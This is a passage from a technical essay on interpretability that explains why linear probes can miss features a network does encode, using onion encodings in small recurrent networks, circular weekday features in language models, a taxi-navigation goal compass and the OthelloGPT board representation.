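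The second digit can be read by removing the first. Multiplying 0.731 by 10 gives 7.31, and subtracting the 7 leaves 0.31. Multiplying by 10 again gives 3.1, so the second digit is 3. The encoding is linear, but only the first digit is linearly readable, which is another case of the gap that Garg and colleagues identified.

An even simpler code uses the sign of a number for one feature and its size for another. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* challenged entrants to find an unusual encoding in a small text classifier. The classifier detects eight features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food. At one layer, seven have their own directions, but the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, doesn't. The classifier stores it largely along the same line as food.

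A simplified version has four possible activations:

| Activation | Food? | Country? |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | no | no |
| −1 | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |

A cut-off at zero identifies "food" perfectly. "Country" is absent at both ends of the line and present in the middle, so no single cut-off can identify it, but squaring the activation makes it easy to detect. In the real classifier, a linear probe for "country" does no better than chance, while a small nonlinear probe is right about 97% of the time. Solvers also showed that the classifier uses this code. Moving an activation towards the centre usually made the classifier predict that a country was present, and moving it outwards almost always made it stop.

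A linear probe can read "country" well from the same layer's values just before the network sets the negative ones to zero. A researcher who probed there would have found nothing strange. BlueDot built this classifier as a puzzle, so it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such codes. The onion networks are better evidence because their designers trained them only to repeat lists.

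### How the network builds and peels an onion

Csordás and colleagues made lists of random length, from one to nine tokens, and drew each token at random from 30 symbols. A marker followed each list, and the network then had to repeat the list in order. They trained the network on a million lists and tested it on 5,000 others.

They used *recurrent* networks, which read one token at a time and update a single activation, called the hidden state, after each. By the end of the list, everything the network needs in order to repeat it has to be in that one vector. The networks were *gated recurrent units* (GRUs), which update the hidden state by the rule

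new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × new content.

Each unit has its own gate z, a number between 0 and 1. The unit keeps its old value when the gate is closed (z = 0) and replaces it with the new content when the gate is fully open (z = 1).

Suppose a network reads three tokens while all its gates close gradually, from 0.8 to 0.3 to 0.1, and assume for simplicity that the new content added at each step depends only on the current token. The first token enters at a scale of 0.8. The second update keeps 70% of that and the third keeps 90% of what is left, so the first token ends at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.50. The second ends at 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the third at 0.1. All three tokens occupy the same units but differ in scale according to their order.

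The researchers saw roughly this pattern when they plotted the gates of a 64-unit network, which closed slowly and together. In a 1,024-unit network, the gates closed sharply and at different times for different units. Each group of units therefore stopped updating while it held a different token, so each position in the list had its own part of the hidden state.

To repeat a list, the network scores all 30 tokens at its output layer and picks the highest. The first token in the list has the largest scale, so the network outputs it first. The network then receives this output as its next input (*autoregression*) and uses it to subtract the first token from the hidden state. The second token now has the largest scale, and the process repeats.

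Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model that does only this. It adds up the tokens' vectors, shrinking the scale to 0.4 of its previous value at each position, and subtracts each token after producing it. With only two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), the list A, B, A becomes

(1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4).

The first number is larger, so the model outputs A and subtracts (1, 0), leaving (0.16, 0.4). The second number is now larger, so it outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.4), leaving (0.16, 0). It then outputs A again. Any scaling factor below 0.5 ensures that each token outweighs all the later ones combined. The researchers trained five copies of the toy model on the full task, and all five repeated every test list correctly.

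In this toy model, a linear probe fails for the *second* token of a three-token list for the same reason it fails for the second digit of 0.731. The eight possible lists of As and Bs all lie on one straight line. In order along the line, their second tokens are A, A, B, B, A, A, B, B, so no single cut-off separates the As from the Bs.

### Three hypotheses about the hidden state

The researchers first hypothesized, in keeping with the LRH, that the network gives each position in the list its own linear subspace. If so, swapping the contents of one subspace between two lists should swap only the tokens at that position.

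Suppose the network reads K, A, P, D on one run and S, O, N, E on another. The researchers copy the subspaces for the first and third positions from the second run into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the network will output S, A, N, D. To find the subspaces, they trained a rotation of the activation space and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position, without changing the network. This method, a variant of *distributed alignment search*, can find subspaces that aren't aligned with individual units.

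The second hypothesis was that the network stores each pair of neighbouring letters, such as SA, AN and ND, in its own subspace. A network that receives its own output as input could then use the pair that begins with A to produce N after A. Pairs alone can't fully explain how the networks also repeated lists that contain A twice, so they must have had some additional mechanism.

Neither hypothesis explained the smallest networks. The researchers turned to the onion hypothesis after looking at the gates, and tested it with a different intervention. To replace one token with another at position j, they changed the hidden state h to

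h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (E[new] − E[old]), where sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b.

E[new] and E[old] are vectors for the two tokens, and ⊙ means multiplying unit by unit. The scale sⱼ depends on the position j. Its main term, gγʲ, shrinks by a constant factor at each position when γ is between 0 and 1, while βj changes by a fixed amount at each position and b stays constant. The researchers learned the token vectors from scratch, along with separate values of g, γ, β and b for each unit.

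They counted an intervention as successful when the network produced exactly the intended list. The results, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Units | Lists repeated without intervention | Position subspaces | Pair subspaces | Onion intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
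| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The largest networks have a linear subspace for each position, as the first hypothesis predicted. Medium-sized networks mostly store pairs. In networks with 48 or 64 units, only the onion intervention works. It depends heavily on learning the right scales. When the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, its success rate in the 64-unit networks fell from 87% to 21%.

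The linear interventions could have failed because the search method missed linear structure that was there. To check, the researchers trained other networks that received a blank token at each step of the repeat phase instead of their own output. Without feedback, a network can't use its last output to peel an onion. In these networks, swapping pair subspaces succeeded 95% of the time at 64 units, so the method can find linear structure in a network that small. The check is less convincing at 48 units, where the same swap succeeded only 18% of the time and the network performed poorly on the task.

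The onion intervention also works on the 1,024-unit networks, which have linear subspaces, and this weakens its success as evidence for onion encodings. It has a separate scale for every unit, so it can approximate a code in which different units hold different positions. The case for onions in the small networks therefore also depends on the gates closing together and on the failure of the linear interventions.

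The onion intervention is linear in the sense that changing S to K in the first position always means adding the same vector to the hidden state, whatever the other tokens are. This resembles Park and colleagues' intervention version of linearity. So a researcher who knew the right vectors could edit the list reliably even though a linear probe couldn't read it.

### Why the MLP probe failed too

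Csordás and colleagues trained five kinds of probe on the 64-unit networks' hidden states at the end of the list. The linear and MLP probes had to output the entire list at once. Two recurrent probes produced one token at a time, one with its own outputs fed back to it and the other without. The last was an *onion probe* designed for this encoding. It uses a small MLP to identify the largest token, subtracts that token's vector at the scale for its position, and moves on to the next. They ran the same probes on the networks that had learned the task without feedback:

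| Probe | Network with feedback | Network without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| MLP | 4% | 95% |
| Recurrent, without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| Recurrent, with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| Onion | 97% | 96% |

Both kinds of network had 64 units and learned the same task from the same kind of data, differing only in whether they would receive their own outputs when repeating the list. The linear probe recovered 89% of lists from the network without this feedback and 1% from the network with it. A probe validated on one network can therefore fail on a similar one. A researcher who tried the linear probe on the network without feedback would have had an excellent positive control, a case where the method finds something known to be present, but could then have wrongly concluded that the network with feedback didn't store the list.

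The scores of 1% and 4% may understate how much the probes recovered. These must be scores for whole lists, since guessing a single token from 30 would succeed about 3% of the time. A probe that gets each token in a six-token list right 60% of the time, with independent errors, gets all six right less than 5% of the time. A linear probe should be able to read the outermost token, because the network's output layer reads it using weighted sums. A linear probe may therefore recover the first item in an onion encoding but miss the later ones.

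The researchers write in the abstract that the layers are impossible to locate in distinct linear subspaces, but "impossible" covers two claims with different evidence. In the toy model, the claim follows from the geometry, because a token has the same direction at every position and only its scale changes. In the trained networks, different units can have different scales, so the directions needn't match exactly. The evidence there is experimental: the researchers searched for separate subspaces, and their interventions almost never worked.

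The researchers also write that it is "impossible to decode" an onion representation with a non-autoregressive decoder, meaning one that doesn't receive its own outputs. Taken literally, this is too strong. The recurrent probe without feedback decoded 25% of lists, well above zero. More importantly, the onion probe calculates the list from the hidden state alone, with 97% accuracy. Its procedure has at most nine rounds, which one could lay out as successive layers of a deep network that outputs the whole list at the end. That network would be a nonlinear probe, and a large enough MLP could approximate it. The experiment shows that the particular MLPs the researchers trained didn't learn such a function.

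The distinction may not help a researcher much when a probe has just failed. Csordás and colleagues built the onion probe after looking at the gates and guessing the encoding. They also knew that the network had stored the list, because it could repeat it. A researcher looking for a goal often doesn't know how it would be encoded or whether the network contains it, and would have good reason to stop after a linear probe and an ordinary MLP had both failed. Trying ever more powerful probes also raises the worry that led Hewitt and Manning to choose a linear one.

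Tools that look for features without labels don't necessarily solve the problem. The most popular are *sparse autoencoders*, which learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that each type of sparse autoencoder is built on different assumptions about how a network arranges its features, and tends to miss features that don't fit them. Two common types are built on the assumption that a flat boundary can separate each feature from the rest. A third separates features by their angle, which doesn't help when two features differ only in magnitude. Hindupur and colleagues give the onion as an example of a feature that depends on magnitude.

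*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a sparse autoencoder that works much more like the onion probe than ordinary ones do. It picks the dictionary vector that best matches the activation, subtracts it, and repeats the process on what is left. Each step is a linear comparison, but what is left depends on the earlier choices, so the whole procedure is nonlinear. In large vision models, including the image-and-text model CLIP, the method found features that ordinary sparse autoencoders missed. This is a reason to think that peeling can be useful outside GRUs, but it isn't evidence of onion encodings in large models, because the features were not lists stored at different scales.

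### How far the result reaches

In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues list onion representations for only one type of network, the GRU, and one feature, the position of a token. Even among GRUs, linear probes work much better on larger networks. They recovered 31% of lists from networks with 128 units, 89% from those with 256 and 99% from those with 1,024.

Csordás and colleagues think that small networks learn onions because they are short of space. Giving each of 30 tokens a separate direction for each of nine positions takes 270 directions, which is a lot for 64 dimensions. An onion needs only 30 directions, which it reuses at different scales. But lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because the 64-unit networks without feedback learned the task perfectly and stored the lists in a form that linear probes could mostly read. An onion seems to require both limited space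 and a network that can remove tokens from the stored list one at a time.

Large language models have far more units than these GRUs, but they also have far more features to represent, so Csordás and colleagues suggest that they could be under similar pressure to compress them. They suspect that onions can also arise in transformers, but they didn't test this. Transformers may not need onions, because they keep separate activations for earlier tokens and can access them later, so they don't have to fit a list into one vector. Onions are more plausible in *state-space models*, which carry information forward in a recurrent state as GRUs do.

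An onion encoding suits a network that needs its items in a fixed order, forwards or backwards. It works poorly when the network may need any item at any moment, because getting the fifth token requires removing the first four. An inner layer would therefore be a bad place to store a feature that influences every decision, as a goal might.

Numerical precision also limits the number of layers. In the toy model, the ninth token's scale is 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007, times the first token's. Still, Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs easily learned onions with a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, possibly because many units store redundant copies.

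Recurrent networks can also store an ordered list linearly. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes one way to do this for a similar copying task. Each item has its own subspace, and at every step the network moves the contents of each subspace to the next. The next item to be output always arrives in the same subspace, and linear probes could read the other items from theirs. The large GRUs also used separate subspaces, but they kept each token in the same units instead of moving it.

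### Could a plan be an onion?

For someone investigating a network's goals, the most natural place to look for an onion is an ordered list of subgoals. The idea that networks store subgoals this way is a conjecture, as the GRU experiments used only random tokens. Suppose a mouse has to fetch a key, open a door and then reach the cheese. It needs these subgoals one at a time, in that order. What it sees after completing each subgoal could play the part of the fed-back output, prompting the network to peel off that subgoal and expose the next.

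If the network stored this plan as an onion, a linear probe at the start of the maze might easily detect the key but miss the cheese. This null result would be particularly misleading because the cheese is the final goal, and it would be in the innermost layer, where it is hardest to read. A probe for the *next* subgoal, run throughout the episode, would have a better chance, and should detect the key first, then the door, and finally the cheese.

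Psychologists have long considered a similar mechanism for human memory. In *competitive queuing* models, items in a remembered list have different levels of activity, and the person recalls the most active one and then suppresses it. *Can activated long-term memory maintain serial order information?* describes a version that sets each recalled item's activity very low so that it can't be recalled twice. *Toward Understanding the Brain Dynamics of Music* cites some evidence that brains do this, from recordings of macaque monkeys copying geometrical shapes, in which the levels of neural activity reflected the order of the upcoming movements. In these models, though, each item has its own level of activity, unlike in an onion encoding, where the items overlap in the same units.

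Other evidence suggests that plans can be encoded linearly. According to *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, recordings from animals carrying out sequences show separate neural subspaces for the present, the next step and later steps, all active at once. A linear probe could in principle read an entire plan stored this way.

The closest artificial comparison is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is gated and recurrent, like the onion networks, but linear probes could still predict which squares the agent would later step onto or push boxes off far better than a baseline could. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found an even simpler code in a Sokoban agent of this type, in which particular units directly represent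 the tendency of the agent or a box to move in a given direction.

An onion encoding would have been less useful to these agents. Their hidden states are laid out like the board, with separate units for every square, so they can store a route by marking the squares on it. A better test of the conjecture would be an agent that has to keep its whole plan in one small vector and carry out the steps in a fixed order.

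## Circular features and the missing single direction

A network can encode a variable so that linear probes read it easily even though no single direction captures it. The best-known example is the circle of weekdays, which can still be linear in Olah's sense. Engels and colleagues accept this in a footnote to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, where they call the circles linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

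Whether a circle can explain a failed probe depends on what the researcher trained the probe to output.

### Seven days in a plane

Suppose a layer has two units and a network places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. Monday is at (1, 0), and each later day is another 51.4° around. A linear probe with one output per day can use each day's own coordinates as its weights. For an activation (x, y), the output for Tuesday is then

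0.62x + 0.78y,

which is the cosine of the angle between the activation and Tuesday. It equals 1 on Tuesday, 0.62 on Monday and Wednesday, and −0.22 or less on the other days. Picking the day with the highest output always gives the right answer. A cut-off at 0.8 on the Tuesday output also answers the question "Is it Tuesday?" without help from the other outputs.

But no single direction puts the days in order. Along the direction that points to Monday, Tuesday ties with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Tilting the direction breaks the ties, but the values still rise along one side of the circle and fall along the other. If a researcher numbers the days from 1 to 7 and trains a linear probe to output the number, the best possible probe gives Monday 3.0, Tuesday 1.8, Wednesday 2.2, Thursday 4.0, Friday 5.8, Saturday 6.2 and Sunday 5.0. This probe accounts for 66%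 of the variation in the day numbers and puts Monday after Wednesday.

The problem is the numbering, which puts Sunday and Monday six apart even though they are neighbours on the circle. A probe with two outputs, one for each coordinate, recovers every day exactly. The same applies to compass bearings. If bearings are spread evenly, a linear probe that outputs degrees from 0 to 360 can account for at most 61% of the variation, even on a perfect circle.

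Probes for a single value also get worse as the values get closer together. With 360 bearings instead of seven days, the direction for one bearing gives its neighbours a score of 0.9998, so a little noise makes that bearing impossible to tell from its neighbours. The two-output probe would still find the approximate bearing.

### Four points of the compass

Suppose the mouse is now in an open field instead of a maze, with cheese to the north, south, east or west. The network encodes these directions as (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), respectively. A researcher wants a linear probe to distinguish "north or south" from "east or west", perhaps because the field has a path running north to south.

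No linear probe can separate north and south from east and west. Its score is s = w₁x + w₂y + b, so the scores for north and south are b + w₂ and b − w₂, which add up to 2b, as do the scores for east and west. The probe therefore can't score north and south above zero and east and west below zero, because 2b would have to be both positive and negative. The four points are arranged as in the example of the mouse whose cheese depends on whether two signs agree, but turned by 45 degrees. A nonlinear probe can separate them by computing y² − x², which is 1 for north and south and −1 for east and west.

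A straight line that crosses a circle cuts it into two arcs, so a linear probe can pick out a group of values on the circle only if they are next to each other. If the days of the week are arranged in a circle, a probe can pick out the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", because Tuesday and Thursday lie between them.

A probe for whether the variable is present at all can also fail. Suppose the activation sits at the centre of the circle when there is no cheese in the field. Any line with the centre on one side also has some of the compass points on that side. The average of the four points is the centre itself, so on balanced data logistic regression sets every weight to zero and does no better than chance. This null result would be especially misleading, because a researcher could conclude that the network never represents a target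 when it actually represents four.

For a perfect circle of weekdays, the results are:

| Question for the linear probe | Can it answer? |
|---|---|
| Which day is it? (one output per day) | Yes |
| Where on the circle is it? (two outputs) | Yes |
| Is it Tuesday? | Yes |
| Is it the weekend? | Yes |
| Is it Monday, Wednesday or Friday? | No, at best it is right for five of the seven days |
| What is the day's number, from 1 to 7? | Only roughly |
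| Does the text mention a day at all? | No, if texts without a day sit at the centre |

A circular feature can explain why a probe fails to pick out a scattered group of values, place the values in order along a straight line, or detect whether the variable is present. It can't explain why a probe with one output per value fails, unless the values are so close together that noise makes them hard to tell apart.

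In real models, linear probes can use more dimensions than the two in this plane. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that the average activations for the seven days span six dimensions in the models it covers, and that the circle is only the most conspicuous part of the arrangement. With six dimensions, a weighted sum can give each of the seven averages any value, so a linear probe could number the days correctly or pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Whether it would do so reliably depends on how noisy the other four dimensions are. Olah warns against dismissing such smaller dimensions as noise, because a model may use them to keep neighbouring values apart. A circle is therefore a good explanation for a null result only if its plane holds nearly all the usable information.

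Presence may also be easier to read in practice. In the small language model GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found that the circle's radius grows along a third direction, which they interpret as intensity, so the shape is closer to a cone. A linear probe could use the cone's axis to tell whether the text mentions a day.

### When a feature needs two dimensions

Any two features span a plane, so a plane alone doesn't show that a feature is two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into simpler parts in either of two ways:

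- The feature is *separable* if its parts are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place, on the assumption that knowing one says nothing about the other.
- The feature is a *mixture* if it combines parts that are never active together, such as one direction for each breed of dog.

Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers measure how close a feature comes to each. For separability, they try a thousand rotations, measure how much information one coordinate gives about the other in each, and keep the lowest result. Zero bits would mean the coordinates are independent. For mixtures, they look for the narrow band across the plane that contains the most points. If almost all the points fit in one band, the feature is probably one-dimensional most of the time.

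They applied these tests to GPT-2 using a sparse autoencoder. Since each of its dictionary vectors is a single direction, they grouped vectors that pointed in similar directions and looked at the activations each group could rebuild. In the plane of the weekday group, one coordinate always gave at least 0.95 bits of information about the other, and the fullest narrow band held 47.5% of the points. A high share in one band counts against a group, but typical groups scored worse. On a combined score, the weekdays ranked 9th out of 1,000 groups, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

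Irreducibility doesn't determine whether a linear probe will work. The four compass points are reducible in both ways. North–south and east–west are never active together, and turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the points the four combinations of two independent signs. Yet no linear probe can separate north and south from east and west. The circle of weekdays is much harder to split into parts, but a linear probe can identify every day. Researchers can use irreducibility to decide how many dimensions to look at together, which matters most when they are searching for a single direction.

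The researchers don't know how common irreducible features are. They found few that they could interpret, and they can't tell whether others are rare, have more than two dimensions, or were missed by their method.

### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues tested two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama got 29 and 143. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months but got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would achieve, so a model can contain a circle that it can't use for this task.

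To find out whether the larger models used their circles, the researchers trained a "circular probe" at the position of the day's name. This linear probe has two outputs, the cosine and sine of the day's angle. They then replaced these two values with those of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average, so that only the circle carried information about the day. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

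At layer 8 of Mistral, the intervention put the new correct answer 2.58 logits ahead of the old one on average. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a lead of that size makes the new answer about 13 times as likely as the old one. But the result depended on which plane the researchers used. When they applied the probe's plane from layer 8 at layer 6, neither answer came out ahead. A plane they had found at layer 8 with a sparse autoencoder still gave the new answer a lead of 2.32 at layer 6. Someone who had tried only the probe's plane at layer 6 might have concluded that the layer did not use the circle.

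These results show that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they add two days by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how a related model, Llama 3.1 8B, works out which month is six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, but it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered 14, sometimes 114, and never a month.

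The model does this addition at layer 18, at the last position in the question. Probes for the circle of months or weekdays didn't reliably find one at that position until layers 22 to 25. But Feucht and colleagues also used distributed alignment search, the method that Csordás and colleagues adapted to look for subspaces in their recurrent networks, and found that an eight-dimensional linear subspace just after the addition determined the answer almost perfectly. The circular probes had missed this information because they were designed to detect a different shape.

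That subspace contains circles too, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers instead of every 7 or 12. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, 14 is at the same point as 4. A probe for a twelve-month circle can therefore fail while a probe for a ten-number circle succeeds at the same place. Both probes are linear, so the first fails because the researcher trained it on the wrong variable, not because of the linearity premise.

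### A ring or seven spokes?

If the weekdays form a continuous ring, the points between Tuesday and Wednesday should have a meaning. Olah suggested checking whether midnight on Tuesday falls between the two days. If it did, that would be some evidence for treating the ring as one multidimensional feature instead of a collection of one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues had found that the days formed separate clusters with nothing between them. But when they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday", the activations shifted towards Monday and Wednesday respectively.

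Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was small. They combined each day with 22 clock times in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The time moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of about the same size.

They also tested whether the model used these shifts to represent time. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation for Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. They also calculated a direction off the ring from the difference between late and early times. Moving the activation the same distance in that direction made the prediction up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. A researcher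 who looked for the time of day only on the ring would have got a null result, although the model encodes time along a direction nearly at right angles to it.

When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation usually stayed in line with one of them rather than falling between them, and moved 21–27% closer to the centre. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete *spokes*, with the direction giving the day and the distance from the centre giving the confidence. This fits Olah's condition that a stronger feature has a longer vector.

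*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, published a few months earlier, seemed to support a continuous ring. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the seven days and moved activations along it. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the model's preferred answer changed to Tuesday and then Wednesday. Along a straight line, the preferred answer jumped between days that weren't neighbours. Their measure of how far the model's outputs strayed from normal was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line.

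Moving an activation in a straight line from one day to another works badly because the line cuts across the circle. Halfway from Monday to Thursday on a perfect circle, the activation is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, in a region that the network's activations for days rarely occupy. Moving every day forward by one is harder still, because it takes a rotation, which adding a fixed vector can't produce. The vector that leads from Monday to Tuesday would push Thursday back towards Wednesday. A researcher who averaged the vectors from each day to the next would get exactly zero, since together they lead around the circle and back to the start. Failing to find a "next day" direction in this way therefore gives no evidence about whether the network can count days.

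Gupta and colleagues don't dispute the smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues observed, but attribute them to the choice of layer. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of 32, where small changes feed almost directly into the answer scores. When Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2 on the same prompts, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days, as one would expect if later layers pull each activation towards the nearest day.

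The evidence favours seven discrete states, at least in the early layers, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether regions where small changes have little effect reliably mark the states a network uses. They also note that weekdays are already discrete, so a continuous variable such as colour might behave differently. They do say that the circular arrangement is real. The dispute changes little for a linear probe, because seven spokes and a continuous ring lie in the same subspace. It matters more to a researcher who finds nothing between two spokes and concludes that the network lacks some intermediate value.

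### Goals that occupy a subspace

A target's bearing is a natural candidate for a circular feature, and *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports one in a transformer trained to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its origin, destination and turns so far. Although the training routes were random walks, the network learned what the researchers call a *goal compass*, a plane in which the angle of the activation gives the direction from the taxi's current position to its destination.

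The researchers found the plane by sorting rides into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination, computing an average difference for each group, and combining the results. On new rides, the bearing read from the plane had a median error of 18.1°, compared with 90° for random guesses. Intervening on the compass made the taxi travel in whichever direction they chose, again with a median deviation of 18.1° over 12 moves. When they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

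A search for a single direction could easily have missed this. Comparing rides to the north or south with rides to the east or west would have found almost no difference in the compass plane, because the average of each group is near the centre. Comparing north with south would have found a difference, but only along one axis of the compass. Removing that axis would presumably have left the taxi able to head east or west, and someone who tested it on those rides might have concluded that the network didn't use the direction to find its goal.

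The same network also has a goal-related feature that is a single direction. Beckmann and colleagues call it *commit-to-goal*, and changing it makes the taxi either wander more or take a route closer to the shortest one. This direction represents how directly the taxi travels to its destination, whereas the network represents the destination itself in a plane. A researcher looking for "the goal direction" would get a different answer depending on which of these she had in mind.

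Representing locations can require many more dimensions than representing bearings. The network represents the taxi's current position with one vector for each of 4,516 intersections, and 244 of the layer's 1,600 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among these vectors. Linear readouts also work here. At layer 18, they identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. A network that stored its *target's* location in this way would have no single direction for "the target's location", but a linear probe with an output for each place could still read it.

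The taxi network is told its destination in every prompt, so it provides little evidence about how a network would encode a goal that nobody gave it. But it shows that a variable guiding behaviour towards a target can occupy a plane, so failing to find a single direction for a goal is weaker evidence that the goal is absent than failing to find any linear subspace. A researcher might think that a network with the goal would have a 50% chance of encoding it along a single direction, but a 90% chance of encoding it in some small subspace. The earlier calculation compared these two values of l, and the higher one made a null result much stronger evidence.

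The comparison optimistically assumes that she can search for subspaces as reliably as for directions. She has to choose the variable and its format, such as a bearing from the current position or a fixed place on the map, and a larger subspace usually takes more data to find. A linear probe with enough dimensions can also fit any labels in its training data, so she needs to test it on new examples.

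## Why linear probes failed on an Othello model and a grid-world agent

An MLP probe can recover a variable where a linear probe fails, even if the network encodes the same information linearly in another form. Researchers have concluded from such results that the encoding was nonlinear in a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello and in a language model that walks through small grids to a goal square. The Othello network encoded the information linearly, in a form the researchers hadn't tried. The grid model's encoding may be nonlinear, but the linear probe would have failed even if it weren't.

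The weak point in both studies is the detection premise, that the probe would find a linear encoding if there were one.

### A board that looked nonlinear

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc flips any line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own color, so one move can change squares far away.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was given only lists of squares, such as C5, with no rules or description of a board, and had to predict a legal next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. A version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%, so the network wasn't just remembering games.

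The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. They did the same for a network trained on championship games and for an untrained network with random weights. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

| Probe | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 23.6% | 26.7% |
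| MLP | 1.7% | 9.4% | 25.4% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes do better even on an untrained network, because its activations preserve some traces of the moves. The linear probe was only about six percentage points more accurate on OthelloGPT than on the untrained network. On the untrained network, the MLP probe did hardly better than the linear one, which suggests that its results on OthelloGPT weren't simply due to reconstructing the board from traces of the moves.

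Li and colleagues also adjusted an activation in small steps until the MLP probe's output matched a board with one disc changed, then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the new board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. The researchers concluded that the network uses a representation of the board that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

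Li and colleagues had much better evidence than usually accompanies a failed linear probe. They had an untrained baseline, a nonlinear probe that worked and an intervention that changed the network's behaviour. These results showed that the network represented the board and used that representation, but not that the representation was nonlinear.

### Mine or yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the network trained on random games for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than for its colour. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0% accuracy at any layer. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%, slightly better than the 98.7% of the best MLP probe for colours.

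The two sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then

colour = m × t,

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A disc is black when m and t agree and white when they differ, so a linear probe can't read its colour from m and t, just as it can't read the side of the cheese for the mouse with two signs.

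If the network has a direction for whether a disc belongs to the player about to move (m), a black disc's value along that direction flips after every move, even if the disc stays black. A linear probe for "black" has to give the same answer each time, so the pattern it would learn from Black's turns cancels the pattern it would learn from White's. An MLP can recover the colour by combining m with whose turn it is (t). A researcher could do the same with the linear probe for "mine" by swapping its answers on White's turns.

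The linear probes for colours scored as much as 75%, but they seem to have learned which squares had discs on them and little else. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can identify empty squares with 98.9% accuracy after the network's first attention step. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time.

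Classifying discs as "mine" or "yours" suits the network's task better than classifying them by colour. A move that is legal for Black would be legal for White if every disc changed colour, so a network that uses "mine" and "yours" needs only one set of rules for both players.

### Choosing the variable after the fact

The linear probe for colours correctly showed that colour is not linearly readable in this network. The mistake was to treat that as a finding about how the network represents the board. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron equal to the squared distance between two objects. Such a network encodes distance nonlinearly, but it linearly encodes the squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses.

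The same thing could easily happen with a goal. Suppose a mouse can enter its maze from either end, and its network encodes whether the cheese is on the mouse's left or right. A researcher trains a linear probe to predict whether the cheese is in the east or west arm. The east arm is on the mouse's left when it enters from one end and on its right when it enters from the other. If the mouse enters equally often from each end, the probe may do no better than chance, even though a single direction in the network's activations encodes which way to turn.

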